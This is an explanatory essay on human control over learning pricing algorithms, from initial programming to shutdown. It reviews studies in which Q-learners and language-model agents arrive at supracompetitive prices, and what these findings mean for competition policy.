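# Human control over learning pricing algorithms, from programming to shutdown

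## What people decide, and what the algorithm decides

Algorithmic pricing is the use of computer programs to set prices, or to recommend prices to a person who then approves them. Airlines adopted it early, and British Airways seems to have been first, in the 1970s, according to *Algorithmic Pricing* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2019). Hotels and insurers have since adopted it too. It is also used for concert tickets and ridesharing, according to Canada's competition authority, the Competition Bureau (2026). More than 60 companies offer algorithmic pricing services in Canada, according to the Bureau's discussion paper *Algorithmic pricing and competition* (2025).

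Some pricing software follows the same formula until a person rewrites it. A learning pricing algorithm changes how it sets prices in response to results, so its owner can know every setting on launch day and still have little idea what it will charge in six months. People pick the algorithm's goal, choose when to launch it and can switch it off. While the algorithm is running, prices across a whole market may move in a way that nobody chose or possibly even notices.

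### Kinds of pricing software

The simplest kind is the fixed-rule algorithm, which applies a pricing formula that only a person can change. Small sellers on Amazon use it through a dashboard. Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026), in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, built a simplified copy of such a dashboard for a laboratory experiment. The seller enters a starting price, a rule for when its offer is winning the sale, another for when it is losing, and what to do at the top and bottom of the permitted range. A typical rule is "Go one below the other seller." These few settings allow 67,068 distinct algorithms. Hillenbrand and colleagues, citing work from 2023, describe fixed rules as still vastly more common than learning software in online retail.

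Airlines and hotels have long used software that estimates, from past prices and sales, how many people will buy at each price, then picks the price with the highest expected profit. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) analyses a version in which a seller's demand is a constant, minus an amount that rises with its own price, plus an amount that rises with its rivals' prices, plus noise. The software re-estimates this relationship every round, computes the best price and adds a small random change to see how buyers respond. A system that updates its own estimates and prices unaided is a learning pricing algorithm. If staff have to refit it every quarter, it is a frozen model between refits, meaning a trained algorithm that still sets prices but no longer learns. The refit is called retraining.

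A reinforcement learner does not need a model of demand. It tries prices, records the resulting profit and shifts towards the more profitable ones. According to Calvano and colleagues, the programmer still chooses which facts the price may depend on (such as the rival's last price), how often the software experiments, and how much weight recent results get relative to older ones. The software starts with arbitrary estimates of what each action is worth and corrects them from experience. Some of the prices it tries will be bad ones that cost the firm money, so the firm can train the software in a simulated market before using it to set prices for real customers.

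Language-model agents are the newest kind of learning pricing algorithm. A model like those behind chatbots receives a text description of the market and its recent history, and replies with a price. Its goal is a written instruction rather than the formula other learners use. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, point out that a standard learner adapts to its rivals only through a fixed statistical update, while a language-model agent can also state a guess about how a rival will respond and pass up a profitable price cut because of it.

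These kinds mix in practice. If a shopkeeper asks a chatbot for an if-then rule and runs it unchanged for a year, a fixed-rule algorithm is setting the prices, even though a chatbot wrote it.

### Four points of control

People can act on pricing software at four points.

| Point of control | What a person decides | What the software determines |
|---|---|---|
| Initial programming | The goal, the data, the permitted prices, the learning settings, any written instructions | Which way of pricing it comes to use in pursuit of the goal |
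| Deployment | When to launch, on which products, and whether prices go live or wait for approval | How its training plays out against real buyers and rivals |
| Operation | Whether to watch, override a price, tighten a guardrail or retrain | Every price, and every change in pricing behaviour, between interventions |
| Shutdown | When to stop, and what replaces the software | Nothing if it stops setting prices; every price if only its learning stops |

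In an override, a person replaces a price that the algorithm has set or recommended. A guardrail is a limit, fixed in advance, on the prices the algorithm may set or the price changes it may make.

How much people do at each point varies widely. *Algorithmic Pricing* (Harrington, 2021) describes a range from staff regularly adjusting the numbers inside the pricing formula to staff choosing only a type of learning algorithm and a measure of performance.

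The choices people make when deploying a pricing algorithm may affect the prices it sets. In simulations by Bichler and colleagues, language-model agents could keep prices high against copies of themselves when they were given the raw history of both sellers' prices and set one price every period. When agents instead worked from summaries of their own profits and updated only periodically, prices drifted down towards the competitive level. Inspecting only the prompt and the model would have missed much of what affected prices.

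The operating gap is the difference between what people decided before launch and what the algorithm does until someone intervenes or stops it. Whether a wide gap does harm depends on where prices end up, which is easier to see in a market small enough to work out by hand.

### Two shops

Two shops sell the same thing and have no costs. Each round, 100 buyers go to the cheaper shop, or split equally if the prices match. Each shop may charge 10 or 8. The entries below give shop A's profit, then shop B's.

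| | B charges 10 | B charges 8 |
|---|---|---|
| A charges 10 | 500, 500 | 0, 800 |
| A charges 8 | 800, 0 | 400, 400 |

In a single round, if B charges 10, A earns 800 by undercutting to 8 and 500 by matching. If B charges 8, A earns 400 by matching and nothing by staying at 10. A therefore does better at 8 whatever B charges, and the same is true for B, so both charge 8 and earn 400 when they could have earned 500. The competitive price is the price that results when each seller does the best it can in a single round, given its rivals' prices. It is 8 here only because the example allows just two prices. If the shops could charge anything, they would keep undercutting each other almost to zero. Any price above the competitive price, such as 10 here, is supracompetitive.

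Now suppose the shops compete repeatedly, with no known last round, and each charges 10 until either one undercuts, then charges 8 forever. A shop that undercuts gains 300 in that round, because it makes 800 instead of 500. It then loses 100 in every later round, because it makes 400 instead of 500.

Whether cheating pays depends on the discount factor δ, which is what one unit of money in the next round is worth today. The future losses add up to 100 × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …), or 100δ/(1 − δ). Cheating doesn't pay when that sum is at least 300, so high prices hold when δ is 0.75 or more. Below that, each shop does better by taking the 800. The threat is also believable, because once the other shop is charging 8 for good, charging 8 is the best reply.

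*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, uses this standard method and gets a threshold of 0.5 for two firms that can undercut each other slightly and whose price war wipes out all profit. The shops need more patience because their punishment is milder. More competitors also make collusion harder to sustain, and adding a third shop to the example raises the threshold to 0.875.

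If the discount factor reflects only interest, 0.75 corresponds to an interest rate of 33% per round. Shops that reprice every day face far lower rates, so the shops' impatience is unlikely to protect customers. For many reinforcement learners, moreover, someone sets the discount factor by hand during the initial programming.

Economists call this outcome tacit collusion: sellers keep prices above the competitive level by reacting to one another, without any agreement. Ivaldi and colleagues stress that it doesn't require communication, which is awkward for competition law because authorities look for an agreement. They also acknowledge that the theory identifies outcomes that could last but gives little help in predicting which one a given industry will reach. Two shops that charge 8 forever are also in a stable position. To get to 10, they both have to arrive at that price and at a punishment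 that deters undercutting.

High prices alone don't prove collusion. *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2019) defines collusion by its scheme of reward and punishment, and gives the example of a government price floor, which raises everyone's prices without any collusion. Software can also produce high prices without collusion. Two programs that have not yet learned that charging 8 is more profitable will both charge 10, even though neither punishes the other for charging less. Buyers pay the same as they would under collusion, but the remedy may be different.

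### Where the operating gap comes from

Harrington's article opens with a story about two competing firms whose managers, unhappy with profits, each adopt a learning algorithm that neither understands. Neither manager knows what the other has done. Profits dip a little while the programs experiment, then rise along with prices. After some months, both managers are delighted with the results and keep the software. Harrington calls such a program an autonomous artificial agent, meaning software that carries out operations on people's behalf, without their intervention and with some knowledge of their objectives. The story is hypothetical, and Harrington says it is still unknown how easily it could happen in a real market. But it contains all three sources of the gap, because the algorithms learn, each reacts to a rival, and the people aren't watching what matters.

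**Learning.** With an algorithm that follows fixed rules or charges its best single-round price, somebody has to write the high price and the punishment into the code. Calvano and colleagues argue that learning algorithms might find both by trial and error, even when the programmer intended neither. The evidence on how often this happens is mixed. *AI and collusion* (2026), from the CMA, Britain's competition regulator, cites experiments that support the concern but reports no overall consensus.

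Learning also makes the outcome hard to predict from the settings. Wu and Zeevi ran three simulations with identical settings, in which two sellers ignored each other's prices when estimating demand. The competitive price was about 1.56, and the collusive price, which maximizes joint profit, was about 2.08. Only chance differed between the runs, but one ended near the competitive price, one near the collusive price and one near neither. With enough continued experimentation, prices converge to the competitive level, and sellers who take rivals' prices into account earn more than those who don't, so Wu and Zeevi don't conclude that ignoring rivals reliably leads to high prices.

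Some of what looks like learning is the result of a human decision. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) studies two firms that, much like the shops, can set a high price or a low price. Each firm hands pricing to an algorithm that is certain to end at the low price, and chooses only how fast it learns. Because the firms earn good profits while prices are falling, each does best with a moderate speed, rather than the fastest, for some payoffs and starting prices.

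This happens with the two shops because each gains more from cutting its price once its rival has cut. Moving from 10 to 8 gains a shop 300 if its rival is at 10, and 400 if its rival is already at 8. So the faster one algorithm lowers its price, the stronger the other's incentive to follow, and the sooner the profitable period ends. A regulator who checked only the final prices of such algorithms would find nothing wrong.

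**Rivals.** Each manager programs one shop, but the market price depends on both. Suppose two shops start with prices of 10 and 8, take turns to move, and follow the fixed rule "match the other shop's last price". Both stay at 8 if the more expensive shop moves first, and at 10 if the cheaper one does. Neither manager chose either result. Still, initial programming matters a lot when rules are fixed. In the experiment of Hillenbrand and colleagues, participants could not change their rules for 50 rounds. Most of the design changes raised prices, mainly because participants set higher starting prices and chose more lenient rules. After that, prices stayed roughly flat.

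Algorithms that react to rivals' prices can push prices up without punishing rivals. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, tracked allergy drug prices at five large online retailers. Two could change prices within the hour, one did so daily and two weekly. For the same products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the most flexible one, and the weekly retailers about 30% more. Brown and MacKay argue that a slow retailer discounts less because it expects a fast rival to beat any discount. In their calibrated model, average prices are 5.2% above the competitive level. Unlike the observed price differences, this estimate depends on the model being accurate.

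A pricing algorithm still reacts to competitors' prices after its learning is turned off. *When AI Gets Cheaper, Do Prices Follow?* (2026) reports simulations in which prices were still changing late in the test in 882 of 960 runs, although the algorithms no longer learned. This can happen when the algorithms' fixed responses form a loop. For example, suppose two shops each charge 8 if the other last charged 10, and 10 if the other last charged 8. If both start at 10 and change prices at the same time, they will both alternate between 10 and 8 until someone shuts the algorithms down.

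Rivals can also bring down a high price. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) points out that a seller may earn more by refusing the software. If a program holds its price at 10, a rival who sets prices by hand can charge 8 and take every customer, at least until the program responds. Studies that assume every seller adopts the software may therefore overstate the danger of high prices.

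**Inattention.** Brown and MacKay note that firms revise an algorithm less often than the algorithm changes prices, so using one involves periods without human decisions. What people check matters as much as how often they check. The managers Harrington describes checked profits, and a supracompetitive price easily passes that test because it raises profits.

Managers may also check too early to learn where prices are heading. Bichler and colleagues found that standard learners that used only their own profits needed between 100,000 and 10 million periods to settle near the competitive price. If an algorithm sets one price an hour, 100,000 periods take more than eleven years. Training in a simulator could shorten that, and learners that made full use of rivals' prices settled within 10,000 periods. But a manager who reviews an algorithm after three months of hourly pricing has only about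 2,200 periods to judge it by.

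## Laboratory algorithms that learn to keep prices high

A learning pricing algorithm may need years to settle in a real market, but a computer can run two of them against each other for a million rounds in seconds. The best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), simulated a market in which two sellers used the same learning algorithm, and ran until prices settled. The programs were not programmed to collude and could not communicate, but they still charged well above the competitive price. Economists have argued ever since about what the programs had learned.

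The software was a Q-learning algorithm, a simple reinforcement learner that stores its experience in a table. Each row is a situation, each column is a price, and each cell holds an estimate of the current and future profit from charging that price in that situation. The algorithm usually charges the price with the highest estimate in the current row, but sometimes it picks a price at random to see what happens.

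### What the programmer fixes

In the simulated market, each unit costs 1 to supply. The two products are similar but not identical, so a seller that charges a little more than its rival loses only some of its customers. The competitive price is about 1.47, and the monopoly price, which a single owner of both products would charge, is about 1.93. The programmer settles the following before the first round.

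| Setting | Choice in the main experiment | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The seller's own profit, now and in later rounds | Defines success |
| Permitted prices | 15 evenly spaced prices from 1.43 to 1.97 | Sets the columns of the table |
| Memory | Both sellers' prices in the last round | Gives 15 × 15 = 225 rows |
| Learning rate | 0.15 | Gives each new result a 15% weight in the estimate it updates |
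| Discount factor | 0.95 | Makes profit one round later count for 5% less |
| Experimentation | A random price with probability e^(−0.000004t) in round t | Makes random prices rarer as the rounds go by |

Nothing in this list refers to the rival's profit or calls for high prices. The range of permitted prices limits the algorithm, but it doesn't help customers because its ceiling is above the monopoly price.

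The experimentation schedule largely determines when learning ends. With the setting in the table, the software still picks about two prices in three at random after 100,000 rounds, one in seven after 500,000, and fewer than one in fifty after a million. From then on it rarely tries a price it doesn't already rate highest, so its estimates for the other prices stay as they are, even if they are wrong.

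### One step of learning

After each round, the algorithm updates the cell for the price it has just charged:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (reward + δ × best next value)

Here α is the learning rate, δ is the discount factor, and the reward is the profit from the round. The best next value is the highest estimate in the row for the new situation, which is the pair of prices the two sellers have just charged.

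Suppose the cell holds 5.00, the value of a steady profit of 0.25 a round at a discount factor of 0.95 (0.25 ÷ 0.05). The seller charges the cell's price, earns 0.30, and moves to a row whose highest estimate is 5.10. The new estimate for the cell is 0.30 + 0.95 × 5.10, or 5.145. The updated value is 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × 5.145, or about 5.02.

So a good round raised the estimate by less than half a percent, and the other 3,374 cells did not change. The estimate also depends on what the rival charged in that round. If the rival's software was experimenting, the cell now partly reflects a random price that the rival may never charge again. Mathematicians have proved that Q-learning finds the best policy under certain conditions, including that the environment follows fixed rules. A rival that is also learning breaks that assumption, so Calvano and colleagues had to run the simulations to find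 out whether prices would settle.

### Where prices settled

The experiments covered 10,000 combinations of learning rate and experimentation schedule, with 1,000 runs of each. A run counted as settled once neither algorithm had changed its preferred price in any of the 225 situations for 100,000 rounds in a row. Nearly all runs settled. With settings in the middle of the range, this took 850,000 rounds on average.

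To measure the result, Calvano and colleagues used an index of profit gain:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The profit gain is 0% if sellers earn what they would at the competitive price, and 100% if they earn what they would at the monopoly price. Average gains ranged from 70% to 90% across all the settings. In the configuration studied most closely, the gain was 85%. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) calculate in *Artificial Collusion* that a seller in this market earns 0.2229 a round at the competitive price and 0.3375 at the monopoly price. A gain of 85% therefore means about 0.32 a round, or 44% more than under competition.

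The gain was smaller but still substantial in less favorable markets. It was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. With two sellers, it was 71% when one's costs were a quarter of the other's, and a little under 60% when one seller kept entering and leaving the market at random.

Calvano and colleagues also tested whether prices would fall if the algorithms were less capable of collusion. Algorithms with no memory of past prices cannot react to a price cut, and they earned profits only slightly above the competitive level. Lowering the discount factor to 0.35 cut the profit gain to 16%, and the coarse price grid alone could account for up to 12 percentage points of that. These results are consistent with high prices depending on memory of the rival's past prices and on the weight given to later profits.

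The programmer still had only loose control over the outcome. With identical settings, only 28% of runs ended with both sellers charging the same steady price. In 37%, each settled on a different steady price, and in the rest they cycled among several prices. Someone who had read every setting could have predicted that prices would be high, but not what they would be or which seller would do better.

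### A forced price cut

Once prices had settled, Calvano and colleagues forced one seller to undercut the other for a single round, then returned control to its software. The other seller lowered its price in the next round. In runs that had settled at 1.78, it lowered its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, regardless of the size of the forced cut. Both prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven rounds. The seller that had made the forced cut was worse off in more than 95% of cases, typically by 3% to 4% of its discounted profit.

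A manager's brief override would look much the same. Suppose prices change once a day, and a manager at one firm is uneasy about them and sets the competitive price for a day. The rival's software cuts its price too, profits dip at both firms, and about a week later prices are back where they started. Customers get a few days of lower prices, but the manager will probably leave the software alone next time. Calvano and colleagues found a similar pattern of recovery when the low price was held for five rounds.

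A permanent override is different. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in the same market and then stopped their learning. Against their training partners, the algorithms' prices were on average 67% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Against an opponent that always charged the competitive price, they were only 12% of the way up. A person who permanently took over one firm's pricing and charged the competitive price could therefore lower the rival's price too, though the firm would give up profit. Against an opponent that always charged the monopoly price, the algorithms' prices were still only 22% of the way up, so the change of opponent seems to have mattered more than whether the new opponent's price was low or high.

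Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level for a round. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the other seller's price dropped to about 1.51 on average and then recovered, as it had after a cut. A manager who tried to lead prices up would set off the same short price war as one who tried to lower them.

This complicates the usual interpretation of the forced cut. Calvano and colleagues took the rival's lower price as a punishment, partly because small cuts were followed by even lower prices from both sellers. They argued that a system simply drifting back to its resting point would not move further away first. But the drop also follows a price rise, so it can't be a response specifically to undercutting. It might come from a rule that punishes any change, although no known human cartel has worked that way. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, all 225 situations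 also led back to the same prices or the same price cycle, so recovery was guaranteed whatever had caused the interruption.

### Genuine and spurious collusion

In *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine and Spurious*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues call collusion genuine when a learned threat of retaliation keeps prices high, and spurious when prices stay high only because neither algorithm has learned that a price cut would be profitable.

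The two shops that can charge 10 or 8 show how the spurious kind arises. Suppose their software keeps one profit estimate per price and doesn't account for future profits. Early on, shop A charged 8 in a round when shop B also charged 8, and earned 400. Now both charge 10, and A earns 500 every round. Its software stays at 10 because 500 is more than the 400 it recorded for 8. Charging 8 while B charges 10 would earn A 800, but the software updates only the estimate for the price it charges, so its estimate for 8 stays at 400. If B has a similar history, both shops can stay at 10 indefinitely without either threatening the other.

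Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, tested how prices depend on which profit estimates the software updates after each round. In their basic market, two sellers offer identical products that cost 2 to supply, buyers will pay up to 10, and the software gives no weight to future profit. When the algorithms updated only the estimate for the price they had just charged, prices settled far above cost. Prices quickly fell to just above 2 when the algorithms also calculated what every other permitted price would have earned against the rival's actual price.

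Working this out exactly requires knowing the rival's price and how buyers respond to prices, and real firms know these only roughly. But it still helps a lot just to know that buyers don't buy less when the price falls. If a shop sold 50 units at 10, it would have sold at least 50 at 9.50, and earned at least 475. If the table lists 300 for that price because of one bad early round, the software can correct the entry without trying the price again. Asker and colleagues found this far more effective at lowering prices than extra experimentation, and cheaper.

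The update rule is part of the initial programming, but a manager comparing two pricing products by their goals and price limits would not notice it. Correcting the rule would not always bring prices down to the competitive level. When Asker and colleagues gave weight to future profit, the full update produced significantly lower prices than the partial one, but they were still above the competitive level. Part of this excess came from the threat of lower profits after a price cut. They found that a significant part had nothing to do with threats by comparing models in which the software had no memory of past prices.

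Calvano and colleagues replied that the algorithms of Asker and colleagues experiment differently from their own 2020 algorithms. In the basic version of Asker and colleagues' algorithms, the profit estimate for every price starts far too high, so the software tries each price until the results lower its estimate, and then stops experimenting. The 2020 algorithms tried prices at random for hundreds of thousands of rounds. Calvano and colleagues maintain that with random experimentation, the collusion is genuine even if the software updates its estimate for only one price at a time.

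A fair amount of evidence now contradicts the strong version of that claim. Den Boer and colleagues allowed only two prices, so they could identify every pair of strategies that included a reward and a punishment. Many of the high prices in their simulations came from other pairs. They also showed that strategies without any collusion can produce the same drop and recovery after a forced price cut.

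Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested their frozen algorithms against an opponent that followed the two shops' rule, under which a single undercut ends high prices for good. Within four rounds, 77% of the algorithms had undercut this opponent. An algorithm that had learned to avoid retaliation should not have done this.

They also calculated the most profitable way to price against each frozen algorithm. On average, a seller who priced that way would have earned 17.5% more than the algorithm's actual partner did. This seems to contradict the 2020 paper, in which Calvano and colleagues report average losses of about 0.2% from imperfect play and say that even a smart opponent could hardly exploit the software. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the earlier figure covers a single change of price followed by a return to the old behaviour, while theirs covers a whole plan of changes. They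 are probably right, because Calvano and colleagues describe solving a set of linear equations, which works if the seller's later behaviour stays fixed but not if the seller reoptimizes at every step.

No real competitor would have a rival's complete table, so 17.5% is the most a clever one could gain. That figure fell to 10.4% in five pairs that trained until they met the original stopping rule. Both teams also agree that a one-round price cut usually loses money, as it did in 92% of the newer pairs. The collusion therefore looks partly genuine, because a seller that tests the market with an occasional cut will usually lose money, although one that can plan several moves ahead may profit from cutting its price.

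An authority could therefore search the software for a retaliation rule and find nothing while customers keep paying the high price. Changing what the software updates would probably lower prices whichever diagnosis is correct.

### Training offline or learning live

At deployment, a firm has to decide whether the algorithm should keep learning. The firm can train the algorithm offline in a simulated market and launch it as a frozen model, or let it learn live, so that every real sale may change how it sets prices.

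A frozen Q-learner is among the easiest kinds of pricing software to inspect. Before launch, its owner can list the price it will charge in each of the 225 situations. But the list doesn't show which situations will come up, because that depends on the rival. To test the software, the owner needs a simulated rival, and the easiest one to get is another copy of the software itself.

This method works well for board games. AlphaGo, which beat top human players at Go, trained against itself for weeks, and what helps a Go program beat its copy mostly helps it beat anyone. But two pricing algorithms that arrive at high prices have done so by adapting to each other. Another pair may have settled on different prices and different reactions to a change.

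Calvano and colleagues checked this by splitting up trained pairs and matching each algorithm with one from another run. They turned off experimentation but left learning on. The profit gain immediately fell from 85% to about 20%. It then climbed again, and the new pairs settled in less than a tenth of the original training time, at a somewhat lower gain.

Prices do not recover when learning is off. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso turned learning off and matched algorithms that had trained with different partners, average prices fell from 67% of the way between the competitive and monopoly prices to 13%, and 7.4% of the new pairs priced below the competitive level. Even algorithms from pairs that had settled on the same price did not sustain it with each other. By the end of training, a pair visits only a few of the 225 situations, and only the table rows for those situations contain well-tested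 estimates. A new partner's prices lead to rows that the software last visited during its random phase.

A test can therefore overstate or understate the prices an algorithm will charge in the market. If the firm plans to freeze the model, a test against a copy may show near-monopoly prices that never appear in the market. If the firm plans to leave learning on, a short test against unfamiliar rivals may show nearly competitive prices and miss the later rise. The test has to match the deployment, with unfamiliar rivals and, for live learning, enough rounds for the algorithms to adapt. Some of those rivals should perhaps be human, since experiments that pair people with algorithms raise separate questions.

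Freezing looks like the safer choice for customers, except when two competitors deploy algorithms that were trained together in the same run. Their prices could then be high from the first day, though two firms are unlikely to do this by accident.

Prices may also fall if one firm replaces its frozen model with a version from a fresh training run, because its rival's model didn't train against the new version. But retraining on data from the current market may fit the new version to the same rival again. The rematching experiments don't cover that case.

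### How long learning takes

A computer can run 850,000 rounds of offline training in seconds, so the number is a concern only for a firm whose algorithm learns live. At one price change a day, 850,000 rounds would take more than 2,300 years. At one a minute, they would take about 19 months. Hettich's *Algorithmic Collusion: Insights from Deep Learning* (2021) reports that Amazon's system for sellers allowed at most 30 updates an hour, and at that rate the learning would take more than three years.

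Even the figure for one change a minute is optimistic. The software learns from profit, so a round has to last long enough for customers to notice the new price and buy something. A shop that sells ten units a day learns next to nothing from a price that lasts a minute. Costs, products and competitors would also have to stay roughly the same while the software learns.

Den Boer and colleagues make slow learning one of their main objections. The version of *Artificial Collusion* published in 2026 argues that the software learns to collude only on timescales that are irrelevant to its goal of maximizing the firm's discounted profit. With a discount factor of 0.95 per round, the first 90 rounds carry 99% of the weight in that goal, and during those rounds the software picks almost every price at random.

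The 0.95 may be just a convenient setting, and a real firm may care about next year's profit. In that case, the firm's goal differs from the one in the program, and a firm that noticed this might not choose the software.

Den Boer and colleagues also object that the set-up is a special case, because both sellers use the same algorithm, with the same settings and permitted prices, and start at the same moment. They think this much coordination would take an explicit cartel agreement, which is already illegal. They found that the first alternative pricing rule they tried did better than Q-learning, so either firm would have a reason to switch. Calvano and colleagues did vary costs, demand and learning settings between the sellers, but left combinations of different kinds of software for later research.

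The algorithms also had only 15 prices to choose from, while real sellers can usually price to the penny. With 100 prices, Calvano and colleagues still found a profit gain of 70%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, who kept training time fixed, found a much steeper decline, with prices going from 64% of the way up to the monopoly price with 15 options to 23% with 200. The two measures aren't directly comparable, since one uses profits and the other prices, but in both cases a finer grid left the software with more cells to fill and less experience of each.

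### Faster learners and learners that ignore rivals

Much of the slowness comes from updating one cell at a time. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews methods that use the result of every possible action after each round. These methods are designed to reduce regret, which is the profit a seller missed by not charging a better price, given the prices its rivals charged. For one standard method, average regret per round is at most 2 × √(ln k ÷ n) times the largest possible profit in a round, where k is the number of permitted prices and n is the number of rounds. With 15 prices, this limit falls to 10% after about 1,100 rounds. At one price a day, that takes three years instead of two thousand. The guarantee covers only missed profit, so fast learning of this kind doesn't necessarily lead to high prices.

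*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) shows that another kind of fast learner can also come to keep prices high. Frick put soft actor-critic, a more modern algorithm, into the same simple market. The algorithm uses neural networks instead of a table, so a result at one price also changes its estimates for nearby prices. It can charge any price in a range, and it experiments more where its estimates are uncertain. It also maximizes average profit, so it needs no discount factor, which removes the mismatch over the first 90 rounds.

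These algorithms could reach collusive prices within about 50,000 rounds. That would take 137 years at one price a day, a little under six years at one an hour, and 35 days at one a minute. The German petrol stations that adopted pricing software changed prices about once an hour, and their margins took roughly two years to rise. The simulated algorithms are therefore closer to the pace of that market than earlier ones were, but still slower.

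In 36% of Frick's simulations, the rival's reaction made one-round deviations unprofitable. In the others, a seller could usually gain only a few hundredths of a percent by deviating. This considerably weakens the objection about slow learning. It does less to answer the objection about the special set-up, because two copies of the same algorithm still face each other in an unchanging market. The 36% also covers only one-round deviations, so a longer plan might still be profitable, as it was against the frozen Q-learners.

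Less advanced software that estimates demand from past sales can also arrive at high prices if it ignores competitors. In the market that Wu and Zeevi simulate, a seller's sales are 2.5, minus its own price, plus 0.4 times its rival's price, apart from random noise. Suppose the two prices rise and fall together. A seller that raises its price by 0.10 loses 0.10 in sales but regains 0.04 because its rival's price rises too. The software records a loss of only 0.06, so it underestimates how much customers care about price. It fits the line 2.5 − 0.6 × price, on which the most profitable price is 2.5 ÷ 1.2, or about 2.08.

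That happens to be exactly the collusive price in this market. The software has no memory of the rival's prices and no way to punish anyone. If the two sellers instead keep varying their prices independently, each can estimate the true effect of its own price, and the error disappears.

*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) identifies conditions under which software of this type systematically produces supracompetitive prices. This weakens the objection that such prices arise only in elaborate, synchronized set-ups.

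How long the software keeps misjudging demand depends on what the sellers do next. Wu and Zeevi show that if one seller varies its price much more than the others, its estimates become accurate and its average regret shrinks towards zero, while the others generally keep missing profit. Each seller therefore has a reason to experiment more than its rivals. If they all experiment constantly, prices come down, but every seller keeps losing profit to its random prices. A seller that includes rivals' prices in its estimates avoids that loss.

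People decide before launch whether to feed competitors' prices into the software. Leaving them out, which might seem an obvious safeguard against collusion, could raise prices in a market like this one, at least until one of the sellers put competitors' prices back in.

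## Language-model agents whose programming is a written instruction

Training gives a language model much business knowledge, so it needs far fewer rounds than a Q-learner to settle on a price. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested pairs of language-model agents in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learners. Within 300 rounds, prices were well above the competitive level. At one price a day, 300 rounds would take about ten months, whereas the Q-learners would need more than 2,300 years.

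The owner of a language-model pricing agent programs it by writing a paragraph of English. Anyone can read the paragraph, but this gives people less control than it seems to, because they can't tell from the text what prices it will lead to.

### Two wordings

As before, each unit costs 1, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.93. Every round, each agent receives its instruction, the unit cost, a price ceiling above which nobody will buy, the notes it wrote in the previous round, and up to 100 rounds of history covering both sellers' prices and its own sales and profit. It replies with its reasoning, new notes and a price. The prompt leaves out how demand depends on price and the fact that the competitor is software. The two agents can communicate only through their prices.

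The language model stays the same throughout a run, so the agent learns only through changes to its history and notes. In a test with a single seller, agents that kept their notes found the monopoly price in all 12 runs. Agents whose notes were erased after every round found it in only 6 of 12.

The main experiment used GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, because it was the only one of five models that reliably found the best price when it had no competitor. Under both instructions, the agent's top priority is to "set prices which maximize the user's profit in the long ...", and it is meant to explore many strategies. The profit wording adds that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The undercutting wording allows risky or aggressive experiments and adds that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Neither instruction mentions collusion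 or retaliation.

Fish and colleagues tested each wording in 21 runs and averaged the last 50 rounds. With the undercutting wording, the average price was 1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. Each seller earned 28.6 a round, compared with 22.3 under competition and 33.8 under monopoly. With the profit wording, prices were significantly higher, exceeding the monopoly price in some runs, and profits were close to the monopoly level.

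The pattern held when demand varied randomly and when one seller had a better product. When one agent had the profit wording and its rival had the undercutting wording, both still charged prices above the competitive level, but the agent with the profit wording charged more and earned less.

The August 2026 version of the paper adds 21 runs with a much newer model, GPT-5.2, using the profit wording. GPT-5.2's average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Its average profit was 27.2, only 43% of the way to the monopoly profit. Like GPT-4, it priced well above the competitive level, but it earned less from doing so.

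### What a careful reader would miss

A manager shown both wordings might well guess that the one about undercutting leads to lower prices, but would find it much harder to guess that those prices are still halfway to the monopoly level.

Fish and colleagues asked fresh agents whether charging less than a competitor typically sells more. With either wording, the answer was yes in 20 out of 20 tries, so the undercutting wording changed the emphasis rather than adding the information that lower prices sell more.

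In theory, the two shops that can charge 10 or 8 keep their high price only if they care enough about future profit. To test this, Fish and colleagues rewrote the undercutting instruction so that "profit received sooner is always preferred to profit received later". Contrary to the theory, the change had no visible effect on prices, which averaged 1.685 in 12 runs, compared with 1.689 before. The agents' plans were 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars. Setting a lower discount factor sharply reduced the Q-learners' profits, but the new sentence was vaguer than a discount factor because it didn't specify how strongly to prefer earlier profit.

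Fish and colleagues looked at the plans in the agents' notes to find out why the two original wordings led to different prices. Of 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were about avoiding one. About 60% of these came from agents with the profit wording. That is only a correlation, so the researchers rewound the runs to early rounds, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its other notes and let it choose a price again. Across 3,024 such trials, prices were 0.039 higher on average than in the original runs.

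The content of the sentence clearly matters. Erasing the notes might have raised prices by itself, but prices fell by 0.038 when the researchers did the same with sentences about undercutting. The effect is modest next to a monopoly markup of about 0.93, and fewer than 0.3% of the sentences mentioned price wars. Fish and colleagues conclude that concern about price wars explains part of the high prices, which seems about right.

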